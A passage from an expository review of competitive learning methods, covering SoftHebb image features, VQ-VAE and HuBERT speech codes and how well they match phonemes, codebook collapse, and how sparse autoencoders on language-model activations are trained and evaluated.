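SoftHebb reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three layers. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, it reached 27.3% with five layers, against 14.0% for random weights. These scores were high for methods that don't pass errors back through the network, but far below the best available. Journé and colleagues cite a supervised network that reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Before SoftHebb, Coates and Ng had already reported 82.0% with a simple unsupervised method in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*.

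Labels also influenced the SoftHebb features indirectly. The researchers chose each layer's temperature, patch size and other settings by testing which values gave a classifier the best accuracy on held-out labelled images. Labels therefore affected which of many unsupervised networks the researchers kept, although they did not directly change any weights.

### What pictures of deep units show

The weights of a unit in the fourth layer apply to the third layer's responses, so people can't arrange them as a picture of the input. Journé and colleagues instead searched the data for the patches that activate a unit most. They also started from random pixels and adjusted them step by step until the unit responded as strongly as possible. They checked that this second method reproduced the weights of first-layer units, and that different starting pixels led to the same picture.

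The strongest patches for five randomly chosen first-layer units were tiny and contained simple features, regardless of the object in the photograph. The strongest patches for five fourth-layer units were larger, more complex and specific to certain types of object. The researchers said this suggests that the network builds up from simple features to abstract ones.

Part of the difference would appear without any learning, because the layers are connected so that a deep unit receives input from a larger area of the image. Its patches would be larger even with random weights. The same display for an untrained network would show how much of the rest is due to learning. Picking the units at random was good practice, but those shown are only a sample of the 6,144 in the fourth layer.

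The patches that a unit responds to most strongly also leave out most of its behaviour. If a unit's top patches all show cars, it might still respond nearly as strongly to buses, or to any dark shape above a grey road, and it might ignore most cars. Testing whether the label "car" predicts the unit's responses would require new images of many kinds of car, as well as buses and empty roads. Journé and colleagues ran each experiment on the smaller collections four times from different random starts and found almost the same accuracy each time, but this does not establish whether the network learned the same features in each run.

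Coates, Karpathy and Ng looked more directly for units that respond to one kind of object in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They combined k-means with a second clustering step that groups similar features, and found some features that were sensitive to human faces. They also combined these into detectors that tolerated large changes in a face's position and size. Such a detector is closer to a concept than a prototype is, since two faces in different places may share no pixels. However, faces were common in the data, and the result gives little reason to expect a unit for every object people can name.

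### Later networks and units with assigned classes

Recent work has mostly tried to improve accuracy or to use the learning rules for other purposes. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) returns to single winners in deeper networks, partly because silencing all but the strongest units keeps responses sparse. *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (2025) applies Krotov and Hopfield's rule to a different type of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine. *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration* (2026) uses SoftHebb layers as one component of a system that learns several tasks in turn.

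*Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) describes another method of learning without labels, which reached 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 40.3%, compared with 34.1% for SoftHebb in a network of the same structure. Its features support a classifier better than SoftHebb's, but they may not be easier for people to read.

*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns a class to every unit in every learned layer before training, whereas Diehl and Cook named their units afterwards. In the 2026 networks, the labels also help determine how each unit's weights change. These networks reached about 98.2% on MNIST and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. SoftHebb reached almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 80.3%, but the networks differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly what labels add.

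Even when a unit is assigned a class to respond to in advance, someone still has to measure what it actually responds to. A unit near the input of an image network may receive only a patch of fur or a straight edge, and the fur could come from a dog even if the unit's assigned class is "cat".

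## Speech codes and phonemes

Phonemes are the categories of sound that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". A computer receives speech as thousands of measurements a second, with nothing marking the boundaries between phonemes. Linguists have described the phonemes of English, so researchers can check whether competing units find them. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced a network called the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) and reported this test of it, among others.

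### Codes between an encoder and a decoder

In an autoencoder, an encoder learns to turn the input into a shorter description, and a decoder learns to rebuild an approximation of the input from that description. The VQ-VAE adds a codebook between the two, which is a fixed-size list of learned vectors called codes. For each short stretch of speech, the network replaces the encoder's output with the nearest code and passes that code to the decoder.

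Suppose the encoder's output is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, so the first code wins and the decoder receives (1, 0). The simple competitive rule, with codes as the competing units, then moves the winning code towards the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the code moves to (0.99, 0.02). Van den Oord and colleagues also describe a version in which each code follows a running average of the outputs it wins, much as in k-means.

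The encoder and decoder learn from the error in the rebuilt sound. A tiny change in the encoder's output usually does not change which code is nearest, so the rebuilt sound stays the same and the error does not show how the encoder should improve. The researchers worked out how the decoder's input should change to reduce the error, and applied that change to the encoder's output as if the codebook were not there.

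| What training reduces | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Error in the rebuilt sound | Encoder and decoder |
| Distance from the winning code to a fixed encoder output | Winning code |
| Distance from the encoder output to a fixed winning code | Encoder |

The last of these distances keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codes. The researchers gave it a weight of 0.25, but weights from 0.1 to 2.0 worked about equally well.

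Only the codes learn by competition. The error in the rebuilt sound affects them only indirectly, by changing the encoder outputs they compete for. Rumelhart and Zipser's units could not group lines by orientation because overlap was their only measure of similarity. An encoder can place two recordings close together when that helps the decoder, even if their raw values hardly overlap. But a code is an average of encoder outputs, not of sounds, so researchers cannot tell what it stands for by looking at it. They have to examine the sounds assigned to it.

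### Matching codes with phonemes

Van den Oord and colleagues first trained a network with 512 codes on recordings of 109 speakers. The rebuilt speech kept the original words, but its prosody (rhythm and intonation) changed. When they gave the decoder a different speaker's identity, the same words came out in that speaker's voice. They concluded that the codes kept the content and left out the speaker's voice.

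The network had no transcripts, but its decoder received a label identifying the speaker along with the codes. Using the limited codes to describe the speaker's voice would therefore have helped little. By supplying the label, the designers steered the codes away from voice, though they did not specify any phonemes.

For the phoneme test, the researchers used a network that produced one of 128 codes every 40 milliseconds. They matched each code to whichever of 41 phonemes most often accompanied it, and that phoneme was correct 49.3% of the time. Codes that carried no information would have scored 7.2%, the result of always guessing the most common phoneme.

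Van den Oord and colleagues add that the meaning of a code might depend on the codes before it, much as a letter in "th" or "sh" depends on its neighbour. In that case, a method that used several codes together would score higher. So 49.3% measures how well people can read the codes one at a time, and the network may hold more information about phonemes.

### Why more codes give a higher score

The accuracy in this test is the average purity of the codes, and purity can rise for uninteresting reasons. In an invented example, one code wins twelve stretches of speech, six of "s" and six of "z". The designer then adds codes, and coin tosses decide which code wins each stretch:

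| Number of codes | What the codes win | Purity | Share of each sound won by its most common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 s and 6 z | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 s and 2 z; 2 s and 4 z | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 3 s; 1 s and 2 z; 2 s and 1 z; 3 z | 83% | 50% |
| 12 | One stretch each | 100% | 17% |

The new codes have nothing to do with the difference between "s" and "z". Purity still rises, because each code is named after whichever sound happened to land in it more often. Splitting a code can never lower purity, since the largest counts in the two parts add up to at least the largest count in the whole. If coin tosses assigned new recordings to the same codes, the names would be right only about half the time. A fair test therefore requires naming the codes on one set of recordings and scoring those names on another.

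This kind of luck matters most when each code has few recordings. With 128 codes and a large sample, it could explain very little of the gap between 7.2% and 49.3%.

The last column of the table helps detect another problem, the splitting of one phoneme across several codes. If a pure "s" code splits into one for men's voices and one for women's, purity stays at 100% even on new recordings, but the share of "s" won by its most common code falls. *HuBERT* (2021), which introduced a speech network that many later systems use, reports both measures and warns against comparing purity between codebooks of different sizes.

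HuBERT also uses clustering, but to create training targets, so nobody needed to transcribe the speech. Its designers ran k-means on simple measurements of the sound to get 100 groups. They then hid parts of the recordings and trained a network to predict which groups the hidden parts belonged to. Next they ran k-means on the network's internal responses, this time with 500 groups, and trained again on the new groups.

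### Parts of phonemes, neighbouring sounds and voices

A speaker makes a "p" by closing the lips, which causes a brief near-silence, and then releasing a burst of air. Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, found that HuBERT's codes tend to represent such a sound as a sequence, with different codes for the closure and the release. They concluded that the codes correspond to events smaller than phonemes. A code for the closure might also appear during "t" and "k", which begin with a similar near-silence. It would then have low purity against phonemes, even though "the silence before a burst" describes it well.

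In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) examined which codes each phoneme produces. They studied two speech networks, wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR, on 6,300 English sentences. No phoneme had a single code of its own. On average, a phoneme's codes were as varied as if it used about 16 codes equally often in wav2vec 2.0 and about 11 in XLSR. Vowels had more varied codes than consonants, which fits with speakers pronouncing vowels more variably.

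Similar-sounding phonemes shared codes. The closest match for "g" was "k", and for "sh" it was "ch". A single code may therefore reliably indicate the kind of sound but not the exact phoneme.

Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, scored from 0 to 100 how closely codes match phonemes and speakers. The score falls when a code mixes several categories or when one category is spread over many codes. The results below are for k-means codes made from HuBERT's responses and from the simple sound measurements that HuBERT's designers started with.

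| Source of the codes | Number of codes | Match with phonemes | Match with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 50 | 42.49 | 0.73 |
| HuBERT | 200 | 46.64 | 1.95 |
| HuBERT | 2,000 | 43.32 | 5.15 |
| Sound measurements | 200 | 8.96 | 13.81 |

K-means codes corresponded more closely to speakers than to phonemes when computed directly from the sound measurements, but more closely to phonemes when computed from HuBERT's features. Comparing the two sets of codes is a better test of what HuBERT had learnt than comparing its codes with always guessing the most common phoneme, because codes that only describe the sound can easily beat guessing.

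With HuBERT, the phoneme score peaked at 200 codes and then fell, while the speaker score kept rising. Past a certain point, extra codes mostly split phonemes that already had codes, partly according to who was speaking.

Individual codes have a low speaker score and reveal almost nothing about who is talking, but the clues add up over a recording. When Sicherman and Adi trained a small network to recognise speakers from whole sequences of HuBERT's 200 codes, it was right 65% of the time.

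Sicherman and Adi also tested whether each code stands for one fixed sound. They stored a single recorded clip for each of the 200 codes, rebuilt sentences by joining the clips, and ran a speech recogniser on the result. It got about 20% of the characters wrong. When they instead stored a clip for each combination of a code and its two neighbours, the error fell to 4.7%. A neural network that generated speech from the codes did only slightly better, at 4.1%. A code's sound evidently depends a good deal on the codes around it.

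This dependence may explain why codes seem to duplicate one another. To find duplicates, Sicherman and Adi turned speech into codes, turned the codes back into sound, and coded that sound again. If two codes often replaced each other, they treated them as near copies. They then merged similar codes, giving priority to these pairs, until 2,000 HuBERT codes were reduced to 200. The merged codes did better than 200 codes made in the usual way on a test of which of two sounds a third one matches. When the sounds came from different speakers, the error was 6.07%, against 7.49% for the usual codes.

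Two codes for "s" in different contexts are duplicates for transcription but may not be for generating natural speech, because an "s" before "oo" sounds different from an "s" before "ee".

### Codebook collapse

In some codebooks, most codes go unused. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) defines codebook collapse as the network frequently selecting only a subset of its codes, and notes that it can be particularly severe in large codebooks.

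Codes that never win are dead units, and a VQ-VAE has an extra way of producing them. Rumelhart and Zipser's inputs stayed the same throughout training, but a VQ-VAE's encoder keeps learning, so its outputs drift. The winning codes follow the outputs, while the others stay where they are and may end up further and further away. *NSVQ* (2026) attributes collapse to the combination of a drifting encoder and updates that reach only a few codes.

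Counting the codes in use can miss a collapse. Suppose a codebook has four codes, and one wins 97% of the time while each of the others wins 1%. Every code is in use, but the entropy of these shares is only 0.24 bits, the same as for an even choice among about 1.2 codes (2^0.24). *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) therefore measures both how many codes the network uses and how evenly it uses them.

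The simplest remedy is to move idle codes to where the encoder's outputs are. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) tracks how often each code has won over the last ten batches of data and resets those that have won too rarely to an average of recent encoder outputs. This improved the rebuilt inputs, as did shortening the codes from 64 numbers to 16 while adding enough codes to keep the codebook's total size the same.

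Another remedy, SimVQ, links all the codes so that none can be left behind. It calculates the codebook as

C = S × W

where S is a table of random numbers that never changes and W is a smaller table that the network learns. Each row of C is a code. Because every code depends on W, an update for one winner shifts all of them. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) lists this method alongside several others, including finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), which drops the competition and simply rounds each number in the encoder's output to one of a few fixed levels. *NSVQ* has a remedy closer to Kohonen's map, in which codes near the winner move as well. There is no grid, so "near" refers to the distance between the codes themselves.

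These methods make a network use more of its codes, which usually helps the decoder, but the coin-toss example shows why using more codes does not necessarily make them easier to read. Unused codes are not always a fault, either. Abdullah and colleagues found that, on English speech, wav2vec 2.0 used 56.6% of its codes and XLSR only 24.2%. XLSR was trained on many languages, so some of its unused codes may represent sounds that English lacks.

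### Steering the codes towards phonetic content

Developers increasingly use codes to let language models, which were built for text, take in and produce speech. A sequence of code numbers, called "speech tokens" in this role, can replace a sequence of words. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) divides these tokens into two main classes, acoustic and semantic. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) explains that acoustic tokens come from networks that compress audio, and are meant to keep everything, including the speaker's voice and background noise. Semantic tokens come from clustering the responses of networks such as HuBERT, and are meant to keep only the linguistic content.

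Calling speech codes "semantic" overstates how much meaning they capture. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) reports that all four speech-coding systems it examined preserved much more information about how words sound than about what they mean.

Developers can make codes more phonetic without labels by changing the network's task. Zhou, Baevski and Auli (2020) found in *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning* that codes from a network that predicts upcoming speech did better on phoneme tests than codes from a VQ-VAE, which reconstructs its input. This may be because a VQ-VAE has to store random background noise to reconstruct it, whereas storing noise doesn't help a network predict what comes next.

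A more direct method, called distillation, trains codes to match the responses of a network that is already good at phonetic distinctions, often WavLM, which is similar to HuBERT. Labrak et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, used k-means to cluster WavLM's responses into 250 groups and plotted the groups against phonemes. They took the clear diagonal in the plot as a sign that the codes specialise in particular phonemes. K-means numbers its groups arbitrarily, so a diagonal can appear only if someone sorts the groups by phoneme first, and sorting would give even random groups a faint diagonal. The strength of the diagonal is therefore better evidence of specialisation than its presence.

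Mimi compresses speech for conversational language models. Every 80 milliseconds, it produces one code from each of its eight codebooks. The first codebook learns by distillation to match WavLM's responses, and the other seven supply what the decoder still needs to rebuild the sound. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, examined recordings of 58 people reading one sentence and 55 people reading another.

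Codes from the first codebook had an average purity of about 89%, and knowing the code removed 84% of the uncertainty about which phoneme was present. Shuffling the codes at random still gave 22% for one sentence and 29% for the other on this second measure, for the same reason that coin tosses raised purity in the table. Earlier researchers reported 28% for the first codebook of EnCodec, which compresses audio without phonetic steering, and 71% for that of SpeechTokenizer, which uses distillation. Those figures come from a much larger set of sentences, so the comparison with Mimi is rough.

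Two sentences are very little speech from which to judge what the codes mean. A code that responded only to the "g" in "greasy", a word in one of the sentences, would look like a perfect "g" code, and shuffling the codes would not expose the mistake. Saloev and colleagues compared the two sentences and found that the codes for "g" and "s" in one had almost no overlap with the codes for the same sounds in the other. Someone who learnt the "s" codes from the first sentence would miss nearly every "s" in the second.

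The researchers concluded that the codes correspond to how a phoneme sounds in a particular context. An 80-millisecond stretch is about as long as an average phoneme and often contains parts of two, so neighbouring sounds are bound to affect which code wins.

Saloev and colleagues also replaced every code from the first codebook with the same fixed code, decoded the result, and ran a speech recogniser on it. The word error rate rose from 49% for ordinary Mimi speech to 70%. Replacing a single code made no difference. This suggests that the first codebook as a whole helps encode the words, but the test used only eight sentences from one speaker. The researchers did not replace any of the other codebooks for comparison, so some of the added errors might arise because a constant code is unusual input for the decoder. The test also does not show that any one code has the effect its phoneme would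 imply.

Codes that closely follow phonemes tend to lose prosody. "You're leaving" and "You're leaving?" contain the same phonemes, so a system that kept only phonemes could not tell them apart. Mimi avoids some of this loss by leaving the rest of the sound to its other seven codebooks, which partly encode pitch, as earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests. The codebooks do not fully separate phonemes from the rest of the sound, since each of the seven also removed between 56% and 67% of the uncertainty about the phoneme. Saloev and colleagues give no shuffled baseline for these seven. Extra codebooks also add codes to store and for a language model to predict.

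*ESDCodec* (2026), a system designed to compress speech into very little data, uses distillation to preserve the linguistic content of its semantic codes and SimVQ to keep the whole codebook in use.

*MAUBERT* (Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding supervision. It continues HuBERT's training on several languages with targets based on articulatory features, which describe how a speaker produces a sound, such as whether the lips close or the vocal cords vibrate. These targets give developers a list of distinctions, which they don't get when they copy WavLM's responses. Many languages can share the list because all speakers have the same vocal organs. But the targets don't train the model to preserve differences missing from the list, such as a sarcastic tone of voice, so the codes may lose them.

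## Features of language models found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers have trained competing units on a language model's internal activations to try to find out which concepts the model has learnt.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer adjusts the list based on the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers.

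People can rarely work out what each number in an activation stands for. According to *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025), individual components of a language model typically respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern across all the numbers.

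Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model uses (1, 0) for law, (−0.5, 0.87) for cooking and (−0.5, −0.87) for football. The first number changes with all three topics, so people can't read it as a single concept, but the two numbers together identify the topic. If cooking and football occur together, though, their sum is (−1, 0), the opposite of law. Representing features this way works best when few are active at once, and sparse autoencoders are trained to find directions under that assumption.

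### Keeping the k largest

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a small number of active latents, which are the units of its hidden layer. There are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that keeps a fixed number of winners, k. For an activation x, it calculates

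scores: h = E(x − b)

active latents: z = h for the k largest scores, and 0 for all the others

rebuilt activation: x̂ = Dz + b

error = |x − x̂|²

Table E holds the encoder weights, which determine how strongly each latent responds. Table D holds one direction for each latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's response and sums the results. The network also learns the list b, which it uses to shift the activation before scoring and to undo the shift afterwards.

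In a small example, x is (3, 1, 0.5), b is zero, there are four latents and k is 2. Each latent starts with the same weights in the encoder and the decoder:

| Latent | Weights | Score | Value after the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A and D win. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0, 0) to 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (4.56, 2.08, 0), which is much too large because A and D overlap. The error is 3.85. Training then changes each latent's direction d by

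change in d = η z (x − x̂)

This is the rule Zhou used for images, except that only k latents have a z above zero. Training also adjusts the winners' encoder weights, which in this case lowers the scores of both A and D.

A at 2.25 and D at 1.25 would rebuild (3, 1, 0) and reduce the error to 0.25, but so would A at 3 and B at 1. A low error therefore doesn't show which pair of features, if either, the language model uses.

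### How far this is competitive learning

Latents compete for k places. As in simple competitive learning, the losers' directions don't move, and some units can go dead. However, gradient descent adjusts all the winners' weights together to reduce one shared error. A latent's direction moves towards whatever is missing from the winners' combined reconstruction, so it need not settle at the average of the inputs the latent wins, which makes it a poor prototype. The direction shows what the latent adds to the reconstructed activation, while the encoder weights determine when the latent responds.

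Some sparse autoencoders have no fixed number of winners. They minimise

error + λ × (sum of all the latents' values)

where λ sets the price of being active. Any latent with a positive score stays active, whatever the other scores are. The penalty also makes active latents respond too weakly. If a single latent should have a value of 3, the network minimises (3 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 3 − λ/2. With λ at 1, the latent's value is 2.5. Gao and colleagues confirmed that versions with the penalty shrink values in this way and that the k-winner version does not.

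Other versions relax the fixed k without this penalty. BatchTopK ranks the scores across a whole batch of activations, so one token can have more winners than another. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Yao and colleagues set k separately for each text. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to grade texts for complexity, trained a simple model to predict those grades from activations, and gave more winners to texts with higher predicted grades. In one comparison, the number of winners ranged from 103 to 394. They report better reconstruction than with a fixed k, but the method again relies on a designer's judgement, this time about what counts as complex. Researchers still use the plain k-winner version, for example in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which examines how language models reason.

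### From Mozer's pools to GPT-4

When several pools receive the same input, as in some of Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments, they may all learn to divide the inputs in the same way. Mozer's 1990 paper, *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning*, addresses this by having the pools compete one after another. After each competition, the network subtracts the winner's weights from the input and passes only the remainder to the next pool.

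Mozer gives an example with four inputs at the corners of a rectangle, (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). The two units in the first pool settle at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which separates left from right. Subtracting the winning unit's position from each input leaves (0, −0.5) or (0, 0.5), so the second pool can only separate bottom from top. Together, the two pools of two units give each corner its own code.

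Subtraction would also have helped in the example with four latents. Subtracting A's share leaves (0, 1, 0.5), on which B scores 1.0 and D scores 0.8, so B would come second. Scoring all the latents at once put D second, even though D largely repeats A.

Mozer tested the method by compressing a photograph in patches of 8 by 8 pixels, using 80 pools of two units. At 0.75 bits per pixel, its signal-to-noise score was 2.146, compared with 1.746 for an earlier autoencoder. He admitted some dismay that the method was virtually identical to an existing compression technique. He also argued that discrete codes are relatively easy to analyse. This is true for the rectangle, but in general a unit in a later pool corrects what the earlier pools supplied, so its meaning can depend on which units won in those pools.

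Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, put all the units in one pool and kept only the k largest responses. They trained 1,000 units on handwritten digits and displayed the weights for different values of k. The features were small local marks with k at 100, longer strokes at 40, and too global to divide a digit into parts at 10. The images made of two shapes would suggest this, since a network with fewer winners has to fit more of the image into each unit. A classifier trained on the features had an error rate of 1.54% with k at 40, 1.35% at 25 and 2.10% at 10.

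A small k also left many units dead. Early in training, the network assigned units to groups of images, much as k-means does, and afterwards only those units kept winning. Makhzani and Frey started with k at 100 and gradually reduced it to 15 so that every unit could learn.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a much larger autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Without remedies, up to 90% of the latents in their tests died. They reduced this to 7% in the largest autoencoder, partly by starting each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its direction and training dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the winning latents.

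Gao and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones and measured how well the model still predicted text. By one common measure, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the performance. That measure uses a baseline in which the activations are set to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. By the measure they preferred, GPT-4 with rebuilt activations predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Even if people could read every latent, they would miss much of the information GPT-4 uses.

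### How people read a latent

To interpret a latent, people usually start with the passages that activate it most strongly. Because there may be millions of latents, they now ask a language model to write a description from those passages. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, collected the top 16 passages for each of 36,864 latents in SmolLM2, a small open model, and had GPT5-mini write the descriptions. They then arranged the descriptions on a map so that similar ones lie close together.

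Some of the descriptions state a clear concept, such as keyboard keys and shortcuts. Others list unrelated items. For example, one covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The instructions required the model to begin with "This neuron captures", so every latent got a description whether or not its passages had anything in common. The map helps people find latents to examine, but it groups them by the wording of untested descriptions.

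Researchers automate the prediction test by giving a latent's description to a second language model and asking it to predict where the latent activates in new passages. In "detection", the model judges whether each passage as a whole activates the latent. In "fuzzing", some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 100 passages for each latent, 50 that activated it and 50 chosen at random from those that did not. For ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the judging model was right about 90% of the time. This balanced test is much better evidence than a plausible list of the passages that activate a latent most strongly.

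A description can be 90% accurate on a balanced test and still be far too broad. Suppose a latent responds to one passage in a thousand, and its description matches 90% of those passages but also 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the description would match 9 of the 10 that activate the latent and 999 that don't, so fewer than 1% of its matches would be correct.

Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". Random passages seldom expose such errors because they contain few near misses, such as "stop" in other phrases. Gao and colleagues therefore measured precision as well as recall, using explanations made of simple token patterns. One unit's explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. They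 acknowledged that many of the passages that activated their units, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept.

Tests with people are rarer. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 24 AI experts to read a latent's description, then write three phrases that would activate it and one near miss that would not. The researchers subtracted the latent's response to the near miss from its strongest response to the three phrases. A large difference means that the person could tell phrases that fit the concept from ones that nearly fit.

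The study compared ordinary descriptions with a more formal kind, which combines exact words, forms of a word, categories and contexts. People did at least as well with the formal descriptions for 9 of the 12 latents. One formal description specifies a time followed by "p.m.", and everyone who read it included "p.m." in their phrases, while someone who read the ordinary description took it to mean any time in the evening. But a formal description can be too short. One that said only "days of the week" led people to write single words such as "Monday", but the latent responded strongly only when the day appeared in a sentence.

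The researchers chose latents that already had accurate descriptions, so the study can't show what share of all latents people can read. Their automated tests suggest that many descriptions depend on which passages the describing model is given. When they gave it different samples of a latent's passages, the formal method produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, and the two ordinary methods did so 12.2% and 0.0% of the time. Ordinary descriptions can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, so these figures exaggerate the disagreement.

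### Autoencoders on random models

A description can accurately predict a latent's responses without showing what the language model has learnt. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training k-winner autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and set k to 32. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

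In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random list of numbers every time a token appeared, so the same word had different numbers each time. Scores then fell close to chance.

The control suggests that readable latents in random models come from each word entering the model as the same list of numbers every time. A random network can turn the numbers for "Tuesday" into a distinctive activation, and an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. The description "the word Tuesday" predicts that latent's activation well, although the model has learnt nothing about Tuesdays.

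Heap and colleagues looked for more abstract features by measuring the entropy of each latent's response across different tokens. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. This is evidence that autoencoders find something learned in training that the standard scores don't detect. However, high entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, because a latent that responded equally to eight unrelated words would also have 3 bits.

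Some results favour trained models more clearly. Heap and colleagues saw a gap in scores between their smallest trained and random models, and they mention that Bricken and others found a clear difference in single-layer models. A study of models trained on chess games found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many useful concepts in language already correspond to rare words in the input.

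### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. One version had fixed random directions in the decoder, and another had fixed random weights in the encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at or above 0.8. All the autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents.

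The researchers compared them with fully trained autoencoders on four measures. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder rebuilds. Probing picks the single latent that best indicates a labelled category, such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing changes selected latents for "Paris" to their values for another city, such as Tokyo, and checks whether the model now puts Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. These are the headline results:

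| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version was the strongest overall baseline, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent could raise its similarity to a true feature from 0.02 to about 0.6 without breaking the limit. Its encoder can also freely learn when the latent should respond.

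The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some measures. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance was 0.58 and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions more than 70% accurate. Training therefore improves the autoencoder, but by less than a high score alone would suggest.

The versions differed least in their probing scores. At one setting, the version with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained version, and the version with a fixed random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any category by chance, just as hundreds of genes could separate leukaemia patients whose diagnoses had been shuffled.

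Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They set the autoencoders to match, with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active at a time. Nobody could know the right settings in advance for a real model.

When all the directions were equally common, the k-winner autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers attribute the difference to the strict limit on winners, which allows fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, the k-winner version recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and found almost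 only the most common directions. A rare feature contributes little to the total error, so an autoencoder can reach a low error without learning it, even if it is the feature a safety researcher most wants to find.

These results favour a fixed number of winners, but the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, and real concepts rarely do. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

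### Finding concepts that people can already name

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can use simpler methods that rely on labels. A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Another method subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

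In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with other methods in a benchmark called AxBench, using two sizes of Gemma 2. Taking the difference between the model's average activations on text with and without a concept was among the best methods for detecting that concept. For steering, which means changing what the model writes, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tried to detect harmful requests, including some unlike those used in training. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder latents, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

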